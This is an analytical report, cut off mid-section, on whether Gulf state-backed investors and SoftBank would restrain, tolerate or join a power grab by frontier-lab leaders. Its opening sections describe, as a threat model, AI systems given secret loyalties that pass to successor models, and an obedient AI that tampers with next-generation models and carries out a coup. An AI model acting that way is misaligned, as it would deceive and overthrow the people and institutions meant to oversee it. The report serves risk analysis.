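# Gulf sovereign funds and SoftBank as investors in frontier AI: would they restrain, tolerate or join a power grab by lab leaders?

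## The investors, what they own and what a power grab would be

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are frontier labs, companies that develop the most capable AI models. All three are American and have sold shares to investors from the Persian Gulf. Some of those investors are sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds such as Mubadala in Abu Dhabi, the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) and Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF). Others, such as Abu Dhabi's MGX and Saudi Arabia's Humain, are companies that a government finances or directs. This report calls both kinds "state-backed investors". SoftBank is a Japanese technology group that no government owns. It has committed tens of billions of dollars to OpenAI and took Gulf money into its Vision Fund in 2017.

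State-backed investors want a return, like other shareholders, but they also serve governments, whose interests can differ from a shareholder's. The difference may be hard to notice in ordinary times. It would become clear if lab leaders (the founders and executives who direct a lab's models, staff and computing power) tried to use the lab's AI to take political power. Their Gulf and Japanese shareholders might then try to stop them, tolerate the attempt or help. Which response is most likely depends first on what such an attempt would look like and who these shareholders are.

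### The power grab at issue

A power grab is an attempt by a small group to take political power outside lawful limits. A military coup would count, and so would a slower capture of elections, courts and ministries if it were done unlawfully. A company that grows rich and lobbies successfully has not attempted a power grab. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how AI could make such an attempt easier. They think it could succeed even in an established democracy, and that leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to try.

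Their argument applies only if AI surpasses the best human experts at such things as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. In April 2025 they wrote that this was far beyond the systems of the day. They acknowledge broad disagreement about whether and when such AI will arrive, but note that many researchers and industry leaders find five or ten years plausible. They estimate that if such systems ran as efficiently as a human brain, an AI company could run millions or billions of copies by 2030. Nobody has staged a coup this way, so their evidence is reasoning about capabilities and some comparison with ordinary coups. They argue that three developments raise the risk.

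One development is an AI workforce loyal to the head of an institution. Rulers, including dictators, have always needed soldiers to carry out orders, officials to process them and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people can refuse. AI systems that replace them need not be able to refuse, and a strike loses much of its force once machines can do the strikers' jobs. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar do not expect such loyalty by default, since armies and ministries will face pressure to use systems that follow the law, but they do expect leaders to push for it. In one of their scenarios, an AI company builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits as well, but management answers that these would harm productivity. The finished system then complies with requests that are unethical but legal, which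 could include tampering with the next generation of models. Lab leaders can use this development only within their own company, because they command no troops and run no ministry, but it still helps them a good deal there by removing the employees who might refuse, resign or talk.

Another is the secret loyalty, a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve one person or group against its stated users. In a scenario Forethought describes, a chief executive replaces staff with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation then builds the same loyalty into its successors, until one of them controls military equipment. That system passes the army's security tests and later carries out a coup. Officials and foreign adversaries could plant such loyalties too, but Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar judge that leaders within AI projects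 present the greatest risk. They point to "sleeper agents", demonstration models that conceal a goal until they can act on it. These models are evidence that an AI system can carry a hidden goal, but not that the goal would survive several generations or that a military would buy the resulting system without detecting the loyalty.

The remaining danger is exclusive access to powerful capabilities. A few executives might keep for themselves a system much better than anything the public, rival companies or the government can use, and justify this by citing security or productivity. Once AI does AI research, their lead could widen quickly. They could have the system design autonomous weapons, with no human workers to blow the whistle, or hack the state's existing military robots. Controlling a fraction of the armed forces might be enough, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions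 when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. The executives could also use the system less violently, to plan political strategy, produce propaganda and find weak points in constitutional safeguards. They could do all this even if the government had never installed the lab's AI, whereas loyal workforces and secret loyalties matter most once armies and ministries use AI.

Exclusive access is therefore the most readily available method for the leaders of a private lab. Secret loyalties suit them almost as well, but depend on someone else deciding to buy the lab's AI. Outside shareholders could notice some methods more easily than others. A lab that keeps its best model off the market forgoes sales and uses a lot of compute (the chips and data centres on which AI models are trained and run) on work that brings in no revenue, which a careful reader of its accounts might question.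 Replacing most of the staff would also be hard to hide, though it could pass for cost-cutting. A secret loyalty would add almost nothing to the lab's costs and would not show up in its accounts.

Forethought's summary recommends, among other things, that developers audit their models for secret loyalties, share information about how they use compute, and give several independent parties access to their capabilities. It addresses these recommendations to developers and governments and assigns no task to shareholders. Yet foreign shareholders would have reasons to care beyond their money. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that very rapid AI development could give one country extreme dominance over all others, so that whoever seized power in that country might in effect control the rest of the world. They write that the United States is currently the country at the frontier. A seizure of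 power there could therefore threaten the rulers of Abu Dhabi and Riyadh too.

### Who the investors are

MGX matters most among the Gulf investors because it has stakes in all three labs. According to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026), the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and the AI conglomerate G42, both of Abu Dhabi, launched MGX in 2024. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and a brother of its president. If Emirati intelligence found signs of a plot inside one of these American labs, the official responsible for acting on them would also chair one of the lab's shareholders.

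MGX presents itself more as a business than as an arm of the treasury. NDTV, drawing partly on Bloomberg, reports that its founders designed it to work like a global alternative asset manager, which invests other people's money in private companies and similar assets. In 2026 it closed a $49 billion fund for AI companies, above a target of $45 billion, with money from institutions and private investors in Asia, Europe, the Middle East and North America. It aims to manage more than $100 billion and plans to spend around $10 billion a year on the way there. Unlike traditional Gulf sovereign funds, which mostly invest government money, MGX has to answer to outside investors, who did not invest to support a foreign policy. It is hard to know from outside how much their interests would count against the chairman's wishes.

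MGX also invests in data centers. It and its partners have bought Aligned Data Centers and committed a further $5 billion to expanding it, as Varghese reported in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (2026). In France, it plans up to three gigawatts of computing capacity with the AI company Mistral and the public investment bank Bpifrance. So MGX can be a lab's shareholder and, at least in principle, a supplier of the computing capacity the lab needs most.

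Saudi Arabia invests mainly through its sovereign wealth fund, PIF, which backs the AI company Humain. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also prime minister, chairs both. In each of the two large Gulf economies, then, a member of the ruling family at the centre of government leads the investors. Both governments say their purpose is economic. According to *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (Hancock, 2026), Saudi Arabia wants AI to contribute 12% of its GDP by the end of the decade, and the UAE is aiming for 40% by 2031. Both treat AI as central to reducing their dependence on oil. An investor with that aim would value a stake in a frontier lab for the chips, data centres and partnerships that may come with it, as well as for the share price.

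QIA is Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, and the Oman Investment Authority is Oman's. Kingdom Holding, by contrast, is the investment company of Prince Alwaleed bin Talal, a Saudi royal with no place in the government's chain of command. It belongs on the list because it invested in xAI in the same round as the Qatari and Omani funds.

Masayoshi Son founded SoftBank and still runs it. Its ties to the Gulf go back at least to 2017, when PIF and Mubadala invested heavily in its $93 billion Vision Fund, and it is now a partner in an AI data centre project in Abu Dhabi. Its motives are commercial, and it has a very large bet on one lab. It has no army, territory or seat at the United Nations, which limits what it could offer a lab leader with political ambitions.

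Semafor notes that Anthropic at first ruled out Gulf money on national security and moral grounds, then reversed itself. By mid-2026, both MGX and QIA owned shares in the company.

### What they hold

Companies announce the size of a funding round and name some of the investors, but they seldom disclose how much each one invested, so public information about these holdings is thin. OpenAI's 2026 fundraising is typical. According to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), SoftBank committed $30 billion in February, alongside $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from Nvidia, in a round that valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money. By March the total was $122 billion and the valuation was $852 billion. The valuation had risen by exactly the amount raised, so this was evidently the same round, enlarged. MGX co-led it, but the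 reports don't include the amount it invested.

In November OpenAI collected the first $11 billion of a further round. CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026), a Reuters dispatch, names SoftBank and MGX among the participants, again without amounts. The table below lists reported purchases, which do not add up to any investor's whole stake. "Not given" means that the source in the last column names the investor but not the amount.

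**Reported investments in the three labs, as of 23 November 2026**

| Lab | Investor | Round and date | Investor's amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | MGX | Initial stake, before February 2026 | Not given | Varghese |
| Anthropic | MGX | $30bn round, February 2026 (co-lead) | Not given | NDTV |
| Anthropic | MGX | $65bn Series H, May 2026 | Not given | NDTV |
| Anthropic | MGX | Public offering, November 2026 | Not given | Varghese |
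| Anthropic | QIA | Before June 2026, round not given | Not given | Semafor |
| OpenAI | SoftBank | February 2026 | $30bn committed | Nairametrics |
| OpenAI | MGX | $122bn round, March 2026 (co-lead) | Not given | NDTV |
| OpenAI | SoftBank, MGX | New round at $1.25tn, November 2026 | Not given | CNA |
| xAI | QIA, Oman Investment Authority, Kingdom Holding | Series C, December 2024 | Not given | Hancock |
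| xAI | MGX | $20bn round, January 2026 | Not given | NDTV |
| xAI | Humain | Same $20bn round, February 2026 | $3bn | Hancock |
| SpaceX | International Holding Company, Alpha Dhabi Holding (both UAE) | 2022 | Not given | Hancock |

The xAI and SpaceX rows now describe one company. Elon Musk merged xAI into SpaceX, his rocket maker, shortly after Humain bought its stake in xAI, and SpaceX then went public. Humain says that the purchase made it a "significant" minority shareholder in xAI and that its holding became SpaceX shares. Its $3 billion of xAI stock can only have become a very small stake in SpaceX, which sought a valuation of $1.77 trillion at its listing.

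The best clue to the size of any Gulf stake comes from Anthropic's Nasdaq listing on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) put the completed offering at 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion. The shares closed their first day at $97.17, and an MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that the firm had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion at that price. Because MGX had not sold its shares, the gain rises and falls with the share price. The figure is the firm's own and doesn't show what it paid.

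Even so, MGX probably owns between 1% and 5% of Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX’s record debut* gives a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion at the offer price, counting all the shares that employees and others may yet receive. The first day's rise would bring that to about $1.76 trillion. A gain of $20 billion is a little over 1% of this, and MGX's stake must be worth more than the gain, since MGX paid something for it. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*, the only significant shareholders disclosed in the prospectus are Amazon and Alphabet, with around 14.7% and 13.7% after the offering. The prospectus does not individually name investors with less than 5% unless they are selling, so MGX's absence suggests that its stake is below that level.

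For comparison, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC has invested more than $4.5 billion in Anthropic, a stake worth about $15 billion at the offer price, according to Chong in *'IPO and beyond'*. GIC's paper gain at the first day's close would have been around $13 billion. GIC counts itself among the company's largest investors, and MGX's gain is one and a half times GIC's, so MGX is a large financial investor in Anthropic. It is still a far smaller investor than Amazon or Alphabet. Its share of the profits also doesn't give it an equal share of the votes, because, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains, one special share gives a founders' entity 50.1% of the voting power.

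A gain of that size gives Abu Dhabi a reason to want Anthropic to remain a lawful, valuable company. The holding also has a diplomatic side. Fitzgerald (2026) notes in *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* that the listing came while a UAE delegation was seeking closer engagement with American firms.

OpenAI has filed to list its shares but has not yet listed them. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) dates the preliminary filing to June 2026. A confidential filing lets the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, review a draft prospectus before the public sees it. OpenAI then delayed its plans, and its president, Greg Brockman, told a conference in November that he thought the company would be ready in 2027, according to The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027* (2026). The public therefore does not yet have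 a prospectus showing what MGX and SoftBank own or on what terms.

The delay also leaves OpenAI dependent on private money for longer. It had hoped to raise at least $30 billion in the autumn but cut the target to between $15 billion and $20 billion as investors grew warier of spending on AI. MGX and SoftBank still invested. According to Varghese, the March round was already the fifth in which MGX had added to its original investment in the company. When new investors hesitate, a lab has more to lose if a regular investor refuses.

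### Restraining, standing aside and joining

Restraining a power grab means reporting it, voting against it, suing over it or withholding money. Reporting is the simplest, because an investor that learned of a plot would need only the will to tell the lab's board, the American authorities or the press. Voting and suing depend on control rights, which are the investor's legal powers to vote, appoint directors, veto decisions or demand information. A lawsuit might also take too long to stop a fast-moving plot. Withholding money works only while the lab needs more of it. Selling existing shares does not withhold money from the lab, because the buyer pays the investor who sells them. Heavy selling might lower the share price in the lab's next funding round, but that pressure is slow and blunt.

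An investor stands aside if it knows of or suspects a power grab and does nothing. A shareholder whom the lab leaders have deceived is not standing aside, although the two look alike from outside. If the power grab relied on a secret loyalty, investors, like everyone else, would normally not know about it. If it relied on exclusive access, a large shareholder might have grounds for suspicion and prefer not to pursue them. A fund that quietly sells its stake and tells no one why protects itself but is still standing aside.

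An investor joins a power grab by knowingly supplying it with money, territory, compute or recognition. Knowledge matters here too, because several of these investors already provide money and compute in the ordinary course of business. G42, one of MGX's two founders, is developing a campus in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Its first large project, Stargate UAE, is a one-gigawatt cluster on a site planned for up to five, and Hancock reported in June that the first 200 megawatts should start work before the end of 2026. Renting those machines to OpenAI is ordinary business, but an investor that kept them running for OpenAI's executives after an American court had ordered the company to stop would be joining a power grab. An investor would also be joining if it bought shares in a funding round knowing that the round's real purpose was to support one.

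Only governments can grant recognition or offer territory, so the response of the state-backed investors would depend on rulers as well as fund managers. The managers decide how to vote a fund's shares and whether to buy more, while the rulers decide whom to recognise, whom to shelter and what to tell Washington. A fund might refuse to invest more while its government stayed in contact with the plotters. A government could also stand aside while the outcome was in doubt and recognise the winners afterwards, when doing so would be much less risky.

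## The case that they would restrain a power grab

MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so if the leaders of one lab seized power, they would threaten MGX's investments in the other two. A lab leader who had taken control of the state would have little reason to leave comparable AI in the hands of two competitors. An investor in only one lab would not face that loss and might take the risk of backing its leaders. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX talks AI investment strategy, deal access* reports that MGX's investment chief sees OpenAI winning with consumers, Anthropic with businesses and xAI in robotics. On that view, MGX earns the most if all three labs stay in business.

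Nobody seems to have made the full argument that this would lead Gulf funds to restrain a power grab, but parts of it appear separately in reporting on MGX's portfolio, American statistics on foreign holdings and the history of sanctions on Russia.

### What a seizure would cost a diversified fund

Suppose a fund holds $20 billion in each of three labs, and the leaders of one lab try to seize power, with a 30% chance of success. These figures are illustrative, not estimates. If the leaders fail, the fund loses its stake in their lab and keeps $40 billion in the other two. If they succeed, the rivals' shares become worthless and the fund gets only what the new ruler pays it, an amount G.

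If there is an attempt, the fund can expect 0.3 × G + 0.7 × 40, or 0.3G + 28, in billions of dollars. Without one, it has 60. To be no worse off, the fund therefore needs G to be at least about $107 billion, which is over five times its stake in the plotters' lab and more than twice the $49 billion MGX raised for its whole fund.

More generally, if a fund holds S in each of n labs and the chance of success is p, the break-even payment is

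G = S × (1/p + n − 1).

A shareholder invested only in the plotters' lab would need a payment of S/p, and each rival lab in the portfolio adds another S. If each stake is worth $20 billion, the payment varies as follows.

**Break-even payment in the illustration, by number of labs held**

| Chance of success | Plotters' lab only | Plotters' lab and one rival | Plotters' lab and two rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
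| 10% | $200bn | $220bn | $240bn |
| 30% | $67bn | $87bn | $107bn |
| 60% | $33bn | $53bn | $73bn |
| 90% | $22bn | $42bn | $62bn |

If the plot is unlikely to succeed, the risk of failure is enough to deter any shareholder, and stakes in rival labs matter little. If it is likely to succeed, a fund invested in all three labs needs a payoff almost three times as large as a fund invested in one to make backing it worthwhile. Owning stakes in the rivals therefore makes the most difference when the plot is most dangerous. The argument fits MGX better than QIA, which has backed two of the labs, and much better than Humain or SoftBank, which have each backed one.

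Two of the assumptions are pessimistic. New managers might rescue a lab after a failed plot, since its models and chips would still be there, and a new ruler might let the rival labs stay in business. If the plotters' lab kept half its value after a failure and the rivals kept half of theirs after a success, G would fall to about $63 billion, still more than three times the stake. But G is the expected payment, so a fund that doubted the ruler's word would demand a larger promise.

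The example compares a seizure with a world in which nobody attempts one, so it shows what the fund would want beforehand. Once an attempt is under way, keeping the original $60 billion is no longer an option, so the example best supports prevention. A fund that reasoned this way would have grounds to press all three labs for safeguards, such as audits for secret loyalties, long before it suspected anyone. When MGX joined Anthropic's $65 billion round, it said the money would support research into safety and into how models produce their answers, as Varghese reports. Such research might help expose a secret loyalty, but the announcement is weak evidence that MGX asks to see the results.

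### The rest of the portfolio

The labs are a small part of what the Gulf owns in America. A U.S. Treasury survey found that in June 2025 investors in the UAE held $333 billion of American securities and investors in Saudi Arabia held $361 billion, most of it in shares. In *The Trump Presidency, Iran War, and U.S.-Gulf Economic Relationship*, Callen puts the total for the six Gulf monarchies at $1.3 trillion. He thinks this could be more than $400 billion too low, because the statistics count Gulf investments made through the Cayman Islands or Luxembourg as belonging to those places. Arab Center Washington DC's *Protection or Vulnerability?* estimates that the Gulf's sovereign wealth funds alone have $2 trillion in America, out of the roughly $6 trillion they manage. The estimates aren't fully comparable, since the Treasury's data include private investors but leave out stakes that bring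 lasting control of a business.

Even the lowest of these figures is far larger than any known stake in a lab. The UAE's American shares came to $231 billion in the Treasury survey. If a seizure of power cut their price by 10%, the loss would be $23 billion, more than the fund in the example has in the plotters' lab. A fall of that size is plausible because a share is a claim on profits that courts will enforce, and a ruler above the courts could ignore that claim. But prices might recover, or even rise, if the new ruler left property alone and AI brought rapid growth.

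MGX doesn't own most of these assets. They belong to other Emirati funds and to private investors, so a loss on them would trouble Abu Dhabi's rulers more than MGX's managers. But MGX has a smaller exposure of the same kind, since Fitzgerald reports that it plans to put up to 80% of its portfolio into American projects. Gulf sovereign funds' exposure to the United States is also growing. They invested $70 billion there in 2025, more than double the previous year's amount, according to *Gulf sovereign funds ramp up US bets* (Martin, 2026). Semafor's *Gulf sovereign funds on track for record year* (2026) reports that Gulf funds invested $53.9 billion in the first half of 2026, almost half of it in the United States, despite the war between Iran and the United States and Israel.

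### What happened to Russia's reserves

Foreign governments can freeze assets held abroad. In February 2022, after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Washington barred Americans from dealing with Russia's central bank and its National Wealth Fund. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Prohibits Transactions with Central Bank of Russia* also announced sanctions on the Russian Direct Investment Fund, a sovereign wealth fund that state ownership did not protect. The European Union blocked the central bank's assets too. A Treasury spokeswoman cited by Sahara Reporters (2022) said the American and European measures would immobilise nearly half of Russia's estimated $630 billion in reserves. Firestone (2026), in *Belgium’s ‘Golden Goose’ Is Keeping Billions From Ukraine*, puts the total frozen by Western governments at $300 billion.

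More than four years later, Russia still can't use the money. Most of it is at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and central banks. Euroclear had €204 billion of Russian government assets at the end of September 2026, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's legal siege over assets continues* (2026). In December 2025 the EU used an emergency procedure to keep the assets blocked until Russia ends the war and compensates Ukraine (Fortune, 2025). A Moscow court has since awarded Russia's central bank about €200 billion in damages from Euroclear, but the bank still can't get the assets held in Belgium.

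The EU has taken about €8 billion of the profits that Euroclear makes by investing the blocked cash, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Streit um 200 Milliarden Euro* (2026), but it has not confiscated the capital. An attempt to go further failed in December 2025, when Belgium's prime minister objected to the legal and financial risks. Euroclear told the European Parliament in November 2026 that the latest proposals were still unworkable and could scare investors away from Europe, according to The Kyiv Independent's *'No viable suggestions' on Russian assets yet, Belgium's Euroclear tells European Parliament*. The EU nevertheless reserves the right to use the assets if Russia refuses to pay. Russia therefore still legally owns the money but has been unable to use it for years.

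For a Gulf state that had helped a failed plot, a freeze like this could cost far more than the shares in the lab. In the example, if Washington responded to a failed seizure by freezing $50 billion of the fund's other assets, and the fund wrote them off, the break-even payment would more than double, from about $107 billion to about $223 billion. A state that expected a freeze could sell assets first, but perhaps not many. Callen's figures show that Saudi Arabia sold $19 billion of American financial assets and the UAE $15 billion in the early months of the Iran war, small amounts compared with their holdings. Arab Center Washington DC points out that over the past 20 years Gulf funds have moved into property, infrastructure and private companies, which they cannot sell quickly without large losses.

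The precedent has two limits. Western governments froze the reserves of the invading country but not those of neutral countries, so the threat gives investors a strong reason not to join a plot but a much weaker reason to stop one. Also, if the plotters won, they would control the American government's power to freeze assets and could use it against any investor that had opposed them. Fear of a freeze therefore favours the lawful government only while investors expect it to survive.

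### Other people's money

MGX's outside investors give it another reason to be cautious. *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) lists regional sovereign funds, global pension funds and large institutions among them. *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) names OpenAI and SpaceX among the fund's 14 investments, so these investors own part of both companies and, through SpaceX, of xAI.

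A fund manager ordinarily owes investors care and loyalty, and may not sacrifice their interests for a private benefit. The extent of these duties depends on the fund's contracts and the law where it is registered, but a bargain with plotters would be hard to reconcile with them. A new ruler would probably reward Abu Dhabi with things that only a government can use, such as a security guarantee, and MGX could not pass a share of that on to a pension fund. If outside investors owned half of the $60 billion in the example, their share of the expected loss would be $16 billion with no gain to offset it, which would give them good reason to sue.

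The duties don't clearly require MGX to stop a plot. It might serve its investors just as well by selling early. In October 2026 its board discussed selling some holdings to return some of investors' money sooner, according to *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s third board meeting of 2026* (2026) by WAM, the UAE's state news agency, so a sale would look routine. If MGX sold listed shares because of something it had learned in confidence, it could be charged with insider dealing, which is some deterrent. But lawsuits and prosecutions come afterwards, and they would achieve little if the plot had succeeded and the courts answered to its leaders. Some of the outside money also comes from other Gulf governments, which may be slow to sue Abu Dhabi.

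### Motive, means and knowledge

All this would produce restraint only if the fund cared solely about money, had a way to stop the plot and learned of it in time.

State-backed investors don't care only about money. The break-even payment of $107 billion is more than five times a $20 billion stake, but only about 5% of the $1.974 trillion that the UAE's three largest funds held in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Gulf sovereign funds defy Iran war jitters* (2026). The UAE has also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. An investment is not a gift, but the promise is some indication of how much the government will arrange to keep good relations with whoever governs there. A lab leader who ruled the United States might be able to offer the UAE something worth more than $107 billion.

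Political motives can also favour restraint. If Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are right that a ruler with far superior AI might in effect control other countries, Abu Dhabi would be selling its own independence by going along with a power grab, and it's hard to see what payment would make up for that. Considering political motives as well as financial ones makes the outcome harder to predict, but it doesn't reverse the argument.

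The assumption that they have the means is weaker. Arab Center Washington DC concludes that Gulf states cannot use their wealth as leverage over Washington, because withdrawing it would hurt them more than it would hurt the American economy. They hold 2–3% of US Treasury securities, compared with Japan's 13%. The closest thing to a test is the Iran war, in which the United Nations estimated that Gulf losses could approach $200 billion, yet the funds kept investing in America. Perhaps they saw no way to use their money as leverage, or perhaps their rulers did not want the war to end quickly. Either way, the episode is poor evidence that they would use their money against a coup.

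These investors may have more leverage over a lab than over a government. According to a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, the supply of Gulf money to American technology firms that need large amounts of capital is an underrated weak point for the United States. But refusing to invest would hardly stop lab leaders who were days from taking power.

The easiest way for a Gulf government to restrain a power grab is to warn the White House. Gulf investment has built ties with Jared Kushner, Steve Witkoff and Eric Trump, so Abu Dhabi could probably get a message there quickly. According to Arab Center Washington DC, Gulf investment has also built ties with Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run two of the three labs. A warning about either lab would mean accusing a business partner, perhaps on thin evidence, but a government that was sure of its facts could deliver one in an afternoon.

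The weakest assumption is that the fund would find out in time. If it didn't, its motives and means would make no difference. An investor mostly sees a lab's accounts, where a secret loyalty would not show up. According to WAM's report on the October meeting, MGX's board noted strong revenue growth at OpenAI and Anthropic and SpaceX's rising income from leasing out compute. A press release won't record everything that directors discuss, but shareholders usually follow these figures, and a lab could do well on all of them while its leaders prepared a coup. Owning data centres would help only a little, because a landlord can see how much power a customer draws but not what the customer is training.

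MGX's stakes in rival labs give it the best motive to stop a power grab, but they also make it less likely to hear of one. Each lab has an ordinary commercial reason to keep secrets from a shareholder that also owns part of its rivals, and a plotter would have a stronger one. Emirati intelligence might warn MGX, since MGX's chairman is also the UAE's national security adviser. But if its officers uncovered a plot inside an American company, they would have to explain to Washington how they knew.

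## The case that they would stand aside

An investor that discovered a plot in time to stop it could still say nothing, even if it had no sympathy for the plotters. Sovereign funds get to invest in foreign companies partly by promising not to interfere in them, and a fund that accuses a founder may not be invited to invest again.

Nobody appears to have argued this case in full. Finance researchers have measured how sovereign funds behave as shareholders, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written about the influence that comes with Gulf money. How these investors would respond to a power grab has to be inferred from such work.

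### The promise not to interfere

A passive investor is a shareholder that takes no part in running the company and has no special access to its information. Sovereign funds have reason to present themselves as passive, because governments worry about foreign states buying domestic companies. In 2008, partly to ease this worry, 26 funds agreed on 24 voluntary standards called the Santiago Principles. One purpose was to make the funds better understood as professional, independent and financially oriented investors, according to *Santiago Principles*, a summary by the funds' own association, the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds.

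According to Türkiye Wealth Fund's *Efforts to Regulate Sovereign Wealth Funds (SWF)*, the first five principles cover a fund's legal framework, its objectives and how it fits into national economic policy; the next twelve cover its institutions and management; and the last seven cover its investments and risks. Funds that follow the principles invest on commercial grounds, don't exploit privileged information and have a policy on using their rights as shareholders. They are free to vote their shares or report a crime, but they have no duty to do either.

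Each fund checks its own compliance. Principle 24 calls for a regular review, and since 2016 IFSWF has asked its members to assess themselves, publish the result and revise it every three years. IFSWF wrote thorough guidelines for these assessments with the Fletcher School at Tufts University, but it doesn't require an outside audit. It also acknowledges that local law takes precedence and that members apply the principles differently, so their practices are not necessarily comparable. MGX and Humain aren't sovereign wealth funds, so it is unclear how far even these standards apply to them.

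Fear of a backlash probably does more than the principles to keep funds quiet. Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson (2015), in *The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount*, call this the "passive investor hypothesis". A fund leaves a foreign company's managers alone because challenging them could provoke political opposition or new regulation. It also hesitates to sell a large holding, because managers and regulators might resent that too. Its money becomes "captive capital", and it loses the threat to sell that dissatisfied shareholders usually rely on. At worst, such a shareholder helps bad managers keep their jobs. The hypothesis predicts that funds from authoritarian states will be the most cautious, since they attract the most suspicion. American limits on foreign investors encourage the same caution.

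### How sovereign funds behave as shareholders

Research only partly supports the idea that sovereign funds are passive. Dewenter, Han and Malatesta (2010), in *Firm values and sovereign wealth fund investments*, concluded that the funds are often active. Slightly more than half of the companies they studied had at least one event that suggested monitoring or influence by a fund. Share prices rose when a fund bought and fell when it sold, so other investors apparently valued its presence. The sample was fairly small, at 227 purchases and 45 sales by Bortolotti and colleagues' count, and an event that looks like influence can have other causes. Fernandes likewise found better monitoring after large purchases by sovereign funds.

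Kotter and Lel found less sign that sovereign funds are active shareholders. Their paper *Friends or Foes?* (2008) examined 163 announcements that a sovereign fund had bought into a company. The shares gained a risk-adjusted 2.1% over two days, but the companies' profitability, growth and governance did not change significantly over the next three years relative to a control sample.

The 2015 study by Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson is larger. It compares 1,018 purchases of shares in listed companies by 19 sovereign funds between 1980 and 2012 with 5,975 purchases by private financial investors. For each purchase, the study measures how much the share price rose over the three days around the announcement, beyond what the market's movement would predict. This rise averaged 0.84% when a sovereign fund was buying and 4.82% when a private investor was. Most of the gap arose because sovereign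 funds choose different companies, especially larger ones. After controlling for such differences, 1.31 percentage points of the gap remained.

Their figures on board seats are more direct evidence of how passive the funds are. When sovereign funds bought into foreign companies, they appointed a director in 6.74% of cases, compared with 29.46% for similar private buyers. In their home countries they did so in 30.3% of cases, more often than private buyers did. Norway's fund, which made 402 of the purchases and never takes a seat, lowers the foreign average, but without it the proportion is still about 13%. Mubadala, one of MGX's two founders, appointed no directors in its 16 recorded purchases, even though it bought about a third of the company on average. QIA appointed directors in roughly one purchase in ten.

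The price gap, however, does not seem to come from passivity. It was wider when a fund took a board seat, whereas passivity as the cause would have made it narrower. It was also wider when a fund under strict government control bought a large stake. The companies' later results fit the same pattern, though that evidence is weaker. Bortolotti and colleagues conclude that investors fear political interference more than neglect. Three of the same researchers had leaned the other way in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Investment Patterns and Performance* (Bortolotti, Fotak and colleagues, 2009), which covered 802 purchases. They attributed companies' poor results to pressure on foreign state funds not to antagonise managers, which left the funds unable to monitor them properly.

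*Taming Leviathan* (Bortolotti, Fotak and Loss, 2019) split a similar sample by type of government and found a larger price gap for funds from autocracies (1.57 percentage points) than for funds from democracies (1.12). Funds from autocracies could narrow the gap by signalling that they would be passive, for example by buying small stakes through subsidiaries, but they did this less often than funds from democracies. There was also some evidence that they were more likely to appoint directors and take control. The paper cites work by Knill, Lee and Mauck (2012) showing that political factors influence where sovereign funds invest. In another 2012 paper, the same three researchers studied 231 investments and found that the companies' shares became less volatile over the following five years, but that returns fell by more than the lower risk could justify. They saw no sign of the monitoring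 benefits that other institutional investors bring.

None of these studies tests what a fund does when a founder breaks the law. They mostly measure share prices and business results at listed companies, and their data end in 2012 at the latest, long before MGX existed. The board-seat figures suggest that a Gulf fund would usually have no representative present when a lab's directors discussed their suspicions of a founder. But funds stay passive abroad to avoid looking like agents of a foreign government, and that motive applies less well to a crime, since Washington would have little reason to resent a warning about a coup against it. If the 2015 results are right, funds under political control also intervene when their governments want something. So the rulers would probably decide whether a fund stayed silent about a plot, and the fund managers' habits would be little help in predicting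 that decision.

### Anthropic's change of position

A lab that distrusts Gulf investors can still come to want their money, as Anthropic did. In early 2024 the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its 8% stake in the company. The Block, relaying a CNBC report based on anonymous sources, wrote that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers, with executives citing national security. The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors* reports that the founders had the right to reject potential investors. The refusal did not cover the whole Gulf, since an Emirati investment firm later bought shares from FTX, according to *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025).

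In July 2025 Amodei told staff in an internal message, which WIRED obtained, that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He estimated that $100 billion or more was available in the Middle East and argued that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* reports that he accepted that this would enrich dictators. He wrote that never letting a bad person benefit from Anthropic's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". In Kurko's account, he also blamed a "race to the bottom" in which companies gained a lot by drawing closer to the Middle East, and said that without a common industry position, Anthropic was at a disadvantage on its own.

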